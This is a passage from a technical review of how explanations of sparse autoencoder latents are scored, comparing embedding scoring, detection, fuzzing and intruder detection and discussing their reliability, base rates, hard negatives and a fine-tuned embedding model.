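Low agreement with detection, fuzzing or simulation is evidence against embedding scoring only to the extent that those scores are reliable. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues tested the reliability of all three, along with a fourth measure called purity, on SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They kept the latents fixed, changed one part of the pipeline at a time, and computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value near 1 means that latents keep their scores when the pipeline changes, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor.

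| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of example contexts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in the earlier study, was unreliable under every change, including paraphrases that kept an explanation's meaning.

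These results don't overturn the correlations among the 800 explanations. Each new draw or corpus in the 2026 study also produced a new explanation, so the low figures reflect changes in both the explanation and the test. The tests were also much smaller. Detection used 10 activating and 10 non-activating contexts per latent, which roughly triples the standard error of an AUROC, to about 0.13 for an unrelated explanation. The fuzzing items came only from activating contexts, which makes that test harder.

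The study used a small embedding model to compare the explanations with each other, and found that they remained similar even when their scores changed a lot. It did not test embedding scoring. If Stella's query vectors for different explanations of a latent are also similar, embedding scores would be steadier than fuzzing scores, but they might also miss real differences between explanations.

Chen (October 2026) doesn't test embedding scoring either. He finds that a rule can answer Neuronpedia's fuzzing items from the marks alone, and that the same is true of Delphi's current code. That code always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating context, but rarely marks it in an activating one. A rule based only on whether that token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Embedding scoring doesn't have this flaw because its contexts carry no marks.

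Such a flaw affects a Spearman correlation only if it changes the order of the explanations, and Chen did not find evidence that it does. He compared one model's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's centred contexts with its scores on ordinary text, where a token's position does not help predict its activation. The two orderings of 49 latents correlated at 0.73. He also found a problem in Delphi that could affect embedding scores too. The explainer had already received 10 of the 50 activating test contexts for each latent, so any test that uses those contexts partly measures how well an explanation fits the examples it was written from.

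### The scores beside expert judgement

Researchers often combine several scores because each has its own weaknesses. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool that displays embedding, fuzzing and detection scores side by side. They applied it to 16,384 latents from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with explanations from three language models, giving each latent nine scores. Three interpretability researchers used the tool to sort the latents into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy", meaning that the activating contexts have no coherent pattern.

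Of the three researchers, one disregarded the scores and another reported that they had little influence. The third used them to confirm that explanations were good, but kept the original judgement every time, even when a score was below chance.

Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the latents by fixed rules, using the scores and a measure of similarity between latents. On 233 latents that one of the authors had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8, the rules labelled 58% of the noisy latents as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy. The researchers correctly identified between 67% and 87%. The choice of cut-offs may explain part of the failure, and the study does not separate the contribution of embedding scores from that of the other two. But explanations should score worst on latents with no coherent pattern, and the three tests together did not reliably identify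 these latents.

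## What the score misses and attempts to repair it

The scoring procedure can make an embedding score misleading in two ways. Random non-activating contexts are usually so unlike the activating ones that even a vague explanation is enough to separate them. The embedding model's input also doesn't show which token activated the latent.

### Random contexts and vague explanations

EleutherAI illustrates vagueness with a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers "the bus will stop here", while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop". A useful score should be lower for both than for the correct explanation.

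Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample of 312,500 contexts contains 300 that activate this latent and another 1,200 that use "stop" in some other phrase. An ideal ranker with the broad explanation would put all 1,500 contexts containing "stop" at the top, in random order. Only 1,200 of the 312,200 non-activating contexts then compete with the activating ones, and they win half the time:

AUROC = 1 − ½ × 1,200/312,200 = 0.998

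The correct explanation would score 1, so the two explanations score almost the same. Yet four out of five contexts that fit the broad explanation don't activate the latent.

The actual test makes the difference even harder to see, because it uses only 100 random non-activating contexts. On average 0.4 of them would contain "stop", so about two tests in three would include no such context, and both explanations would score exactly 1. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random contexts can't show whether a latent fires on a token in general or only in particular surroundings.

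The narrow explanation would probably score well too. Similarity is a matter of degree, so a passage containing "won't stop" is likely to be closer to "'stop' after 'don't'" than a random passage is.

Random negatives are also common in other tests. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, scores explanations with a form of detection in which 10 of the 14 test sequences are random.

### Rare latents and the AUROC

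The base-rate problem described earlier for detection also affects embedding scores. According to Paulo and colleagues, most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the data. If a latent fires in exactly 0.1% of contexts, a similarity cut-off that accepts 80% of the activating contexts and 10% of the others will accept 80 activating contexts and 9,990 others out of 100,000. Only about 0.8% of the accepted contexts activate the latent. Yet if the similarities in the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, this cut-off would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93, far above the typical embedding score.

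A test with 100 non-activating contexts is too small to show whether the error rate is low enough. For half of the accepted contexts to activate the latent, the cut-off could accept at most 0.08% of the non-activating ones. Even if it accepted none of the 100 in the test, the true rate could be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, only about one accepted context in 38 would activate the latent.

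Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined how 18 measures of explanation quality handle such cases in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took the correct labels, which mark whether the explanation's concept is present in each input, and corrupted them in two ways. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons tested.

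AUROC passed the missing-labels test, falling for 95% of real neurons, but failed the extra-labels test, falling for only 59%. Simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly showed that AUROC misses extra labels when a neuron rarely fires. It always detected them when the neuron fired on at least 1% of inputs, and never when it fired on 0.1% or less. At 0.1%, doubling the labels lowered AUROC by less than 0.001.

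The random extra labels are artificial, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the correct concepts of image-model neurons with real broader categories. AUROC should fall when the concept is too broad. It fell for 52% of the neurons, compared with 17% when the extra labels were random, so it still missed nearly half of the realistic errors. Balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detection and fuzzing, also failed the extra-labels test.

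The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was one measure that passed both tests. It is roughly the average of the precision measured at each activating context in the ranking. In the simulation with neurons that fire on 0.1% of inputs, the extra labels lowered AUPRC by 0.50. For the "stop" latent, it would be about 0.2 with the broad explanation and 1 with the correct one.

Switching to AUPRC would not help with the present set of 200 contexts, because precision depends on how common activating contexts are in the test. Researchers would have to rank a large sample in which activating contexts appear at their natural frequency, or weight the contexts to undo the oversampling. The first option would take very little compute with the reusable store of context vectors described earlier.

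### Harder negatives

Another remedy is to choose non-activating contexts that resemble activating ones. Larger SAEs tend to split one broad latent into several narrower ones, often with similar decoder directions, so a latent's neighbours in decoder direction can supply these contexts. A neighbour of the "stop" latent might fire on "stop" in bus timetables, and those contexts would show that the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad.

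EleutherAI tried this in July 2024, but its method did not fully account for neighbouring latents that fire together, and a context that activates both latents isn't a counterexample. Paulo and colleagues' later paper still lists the idea as a potential approach, and cites evidence that many explanations can't distinguish a latent from its close neighbours.

Researchers can also search for similar texts directly. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a study of how chat training changes a language model, did this for detection. It joined all of a latent's activating examples into one string, embedded the string with the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and used the non-activating passages with the most similar embeddings. The paper calls this strictly harder than using random passages.

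Delphi has a similar option. According to EleutherAI's guide to Delphi, setting `non_activating_source` to "FAISS" (a similarity-search library) selects non-activating contexts whose vectors resemble those of activating ones. The guide's example also uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The same setting switches on a different explainer, which sees some of these hard negatives next to the activating contexts so that it is less likely to describe something both kinds of context share. Turning the option on can therefore change scores through better explanations as well as harder tests.

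These negatives suit detection better than embedding scoring. If a is the vector of an activating context, c that of a non-activating one and q that of the explanation, then

|cos(q, a) − cos(q, c)| ≤ √(2 − 2cos(a, c))

When a and c have a cosine similarity of 0.98, their similarities to any explanation differ by at most 0.2, and usually by much less. Choosing negatives whose vectors are close to those of activating contexts therefore pushes the AUROC toward 0.5 even when the explanation is good, so part of the drop would come from the choice of negatives.

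Selecting hard negatives with one embedding model and scoring with another, such as Stella, should weaken this effect but not remove it, because both models represent much of the same information about subject and wording. It is still fair to compare two explanations of one latent on the same hard negatives, but it would be less fair to compare the embedding score with a detection score on them. Negatives from neighbouring latents avoid the circularity because their selection doesn't use text vectors.

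Even so, an embedding model given the correct explanation may not rank "don't stop the music" above "the bus will stop here". The relevant difference is in one or two words, and the rest of each passage affects its vector just as much.

### The token that fires

Like detection, embedding scoring does not test which token in a context makes the latent fire. But a detection scorer can look for the one word in a passage that fits the explanation, whereas an embedding model compresses the passage before it is compared with the explanation. This is why the latent for "plus" scored so badly.

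Marking the active tokens, as fuzzing does, would supply the missing information if the embedding model can use the marks. Paulo and Belrose tested this with a variant of the method that compares contexts with each other instead of with an explanation.

### Intruder detection and example embedding scoring

Paulo and Belrose wanted to measure how interpretable a latent is without first writing an explanation. A low explanation score can result from problems with the latent, the explainer or the scorer, and it is hard to tell these apart. They call a latent interpretable if a person can distinguish its activating contexts from other contexts.

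Intruder detection tests this directly. An evaluator sees five contexts of 32 tokens each and must pick the one that does not activate the latent. The four activating contexts come from the same decile of activation strength, and double angle brackets surround their active tokens. In the intruder, the brackets surround about the same number of random tokens. A latent's score is the evaluator's accuracy averaged over the deciles, and guessing gives 20%.

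Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, human accuracy averaged 64% over 105 latents. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. On a set of 40 latents, the two human labellers' accuracies correlated at 0.87, so human accuracy seems to be a fairly consistent measure. But each latent received only 10 to 20 human trials, so a typical accuracy has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

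Intruder detection still needs a capable language model when people don't do it, so Paulo and Belrose designed example embedding scoring as a faster substitute. It takes a set E⁺ of activating contexts, a set E⁻ of equally many non-activating ones, and two further contexts as queries: q⁺, which activates the latent, and q⁻, which does not. For each query, it measures how much closer the query is to its own kind than to the other:

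Δ⁺ = (1/N) [Σ cos(q⁺, eᵢ⁺) − Σ cos(q⁺, eᵢ⁻)]

Δ⁻ = (1/N) [Σ cos(q⁻, eᵢ⁻) − Σ cos(q⁻, eᵢ⁺)]

Here eᵢ⁺ and eᵢ⁻ are the vectors of the contexts in the two sets, and N is the number of contexts in each set. Suppose that "were forced to retreat" has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two other activating contexts, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two non-activating ones. Then Δ⁺ is (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2)/2, or 0.3. If the latent fires in unrelated passages, Δ⁺ will be near zero.

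The method repeats this with many sets and queries and turns the results into an AUROC. One natural way to do this is to give each query a value equal to its average similarity to E⁺ minus its average similarity to E⁻. This value is Δ⁺ for an activating query and −Δ⁻ for a non-activating one. The AUROC is the probability that an activating query has a higher value than a non-activating one.

The correlations with human intruder accuracy given earlier, 0.48 for the embedding method and 0.84 for Claude, come from the July 2025 version of Paulo and Belrose, which used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model with 22 million parameters. The 95% intervals, roughly 0.25 to 0.66 and 0.74 to 0.90, do not overlap, so the gap is real. But detection, which needs much more compute, reached only 0.50 on the same latents, about the same as the small embedding model. Paulo and Belrose considered the method's main weakness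 to be its low sensitivity to the activating token, and thought an off-the-shelf model was unlikely to interpret the brackets around that token correctly.

### Fine-tuning Stella

For the ICLR version, Paulo and Belrose trained Stella to use the marks. Their training data came from a transcoder for layer 6 of Pythia-160M. A transcoder is a sparse network, similar to an SAE, that predicts a layer's output from its input. Paulo and Belrose kept about 300 latents that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, and built 100 sets for each latent. Each set had nine activating contexts, nine non-activating contexts and one query of each kind.

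They trained with a ranking loss that takes a batch of B pairs, each consisting of a query qᵢ and a matching context pᵢ. In its usual form it is

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [exp(s·cos(qᵢ, pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s·cos(qᵢ, pⱼ))]

where s is a fixed scale. The loss falls when each query is closer to its own match than to the other contexts in the batch. Activating contexts of one latent can be about very different subjects while sharing a marked word, so lowering the loss should teach the model to give the marked word more weight. Paulo and Belrose note that this isn't exactly the scoring task, but consider it a reasonable approximation.

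The table gives the Pearson correlation of example embedding scores with four other measures.

| Latents and embedding model | Number of latents | Human intruder accuracy | Language-model intruder accuracy | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M, original Stella | 112 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM2 135M, fine-tuned Stella | 112 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned Stella | 50 | not measured | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
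| Pythia-160M, fine-tuned Stella | 230 | not measured | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The rise from 0.42 to 0.78 is far larger than sampling error would explain. Model size probably does not explain the earlier weakness, because the original Stella did no better than all-MiniLM-L6-v2 despite having 18 times as many parameters. Consistent with the intended repair, agreement with fuzzing, which depends on marked tokens, rose sharply, while agreement with detection, which shows no marks, fell slightly. The fine-tuned model apparently measures something different from the original, since the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.47.

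### How far the repair goes

The choice of training latents could have produced some of the agreement with fuzzing. Stella's training set contained only latents that scored well on both fuzzing and detection, so it may underrate latents that people can recognise but that are hard to describe in words. A score that doesn't use explanations would be most useful for those latents. But selection can't explain all of the agreement with fuzzing, because the latents also had to score well on detection, and agreement with detection did not rise.

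The Pythia result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the other two because some of its test latents may have close counterparts in the training data. The test latents come from a second transcoder on the same layer of the same model, which allows 64 active latents per token instead of 32. Separately trained sparse networks often learn some of the same latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained SAEs on five models, including Pythia-160M, from different random starting points and found that 47% to 63% of latents recurred.

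Agreement is worst on Pythia, where it should be best if this overlap had inflated the results. Fuzzing also agrees less well with language-model intruder detection on Pythia (0.70, against 0.83 for Gemma), so the Pythia latents may be harder to rate consistently. The human comparison uses SmolLM2, so it doesn't have this overlap.

Paulo and Belrose are inconsistent about how their method compares with a language model. In their results, they report a correlation with human accuracy of 0.78 for example embedding and 0.75 for a language model doing intruder detection, and describe the two as equally strong. In their conclusion, they say the embedding method has the lower correlation. That sentence is probably a leftover, since it also appears in the July 2025 version, where it was true.

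The comparison also depends on which language model is used. Elsewhere in the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 0.83 and Llama 3.1 70B reaches 0.76. The 95% interval for the embedding method is about 0.69 to 0.84, so the data can't show whether it is worse than Claude or equally good. Either would be impressive for a model with 400 million parameters.

Fine-tuning did not address the problem of easy negatives. Example embedding scoring uses random non-activating contexts as negatives, and the intruders in the human task are chosen in a similar way, so neither test would reliably distinguish a latent for "stop" after "don't" from a latent for "stop" in general. The high correlation therefore shows that the model and people detect a pattern in the same latents, but not that either has identified the exact pattern.

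### Explanations as queries

Example embedding scoring rates latents without using their explanations, so it can't replace a test of explanations. The "stop" latent would get the same score with a correct explanation as with an unrelated one. Used alongside the original method, though, it could help diagnose a low embedding score. If the latent's own contexts cluster well, the problem is more likely to be the explanation or how the scorer handles it.

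Paulo and Belrose did not test their fine-tuned model with explanations as queries, and there appears to be no published test of any embedding model fine-tuned for that purpose. Their results don't show whether it would work, because the training brought marked passages closer to other marked passages but did nothing to keep the vectors of explanations close to the passages they describe.

Marks would also make the method more expensive. Each latent would need its own context vectors, because "We needed to go back" with "back" marked is a different text from the same sentence with "go" marked. Researchers could reuse these vectors for several explanations of one latent, but not across latents. At the prices used earlier, the cost for 100,000 latents would rise from about $2 back to about $50, which is still less than the cost of detection.

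The non-activating contexts would need marks too, and the placement of those marks could reveal which contexts are non-activating, as Chen found with fuzzing. Marking plausible but inactive tokens would make this less likely. For the "stop" latent, a good negative would be "the bus will stop here" with "stop" marked, which would test the context and the token together.

The training data would be easy to assemble. Paulo and colleagues have released explanations for several full sets of Gemma and Llama latents, and each explanation could serve as a query for its latent's marked contexts. Many of the explanations are poor, so the training set would need filtering, preferably with some human checks so that Stella doesn't just learn to imitate fuzzing. The test should use latents from a different language model and compare the new scores with human ratings of explanations. The original method's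 scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings.
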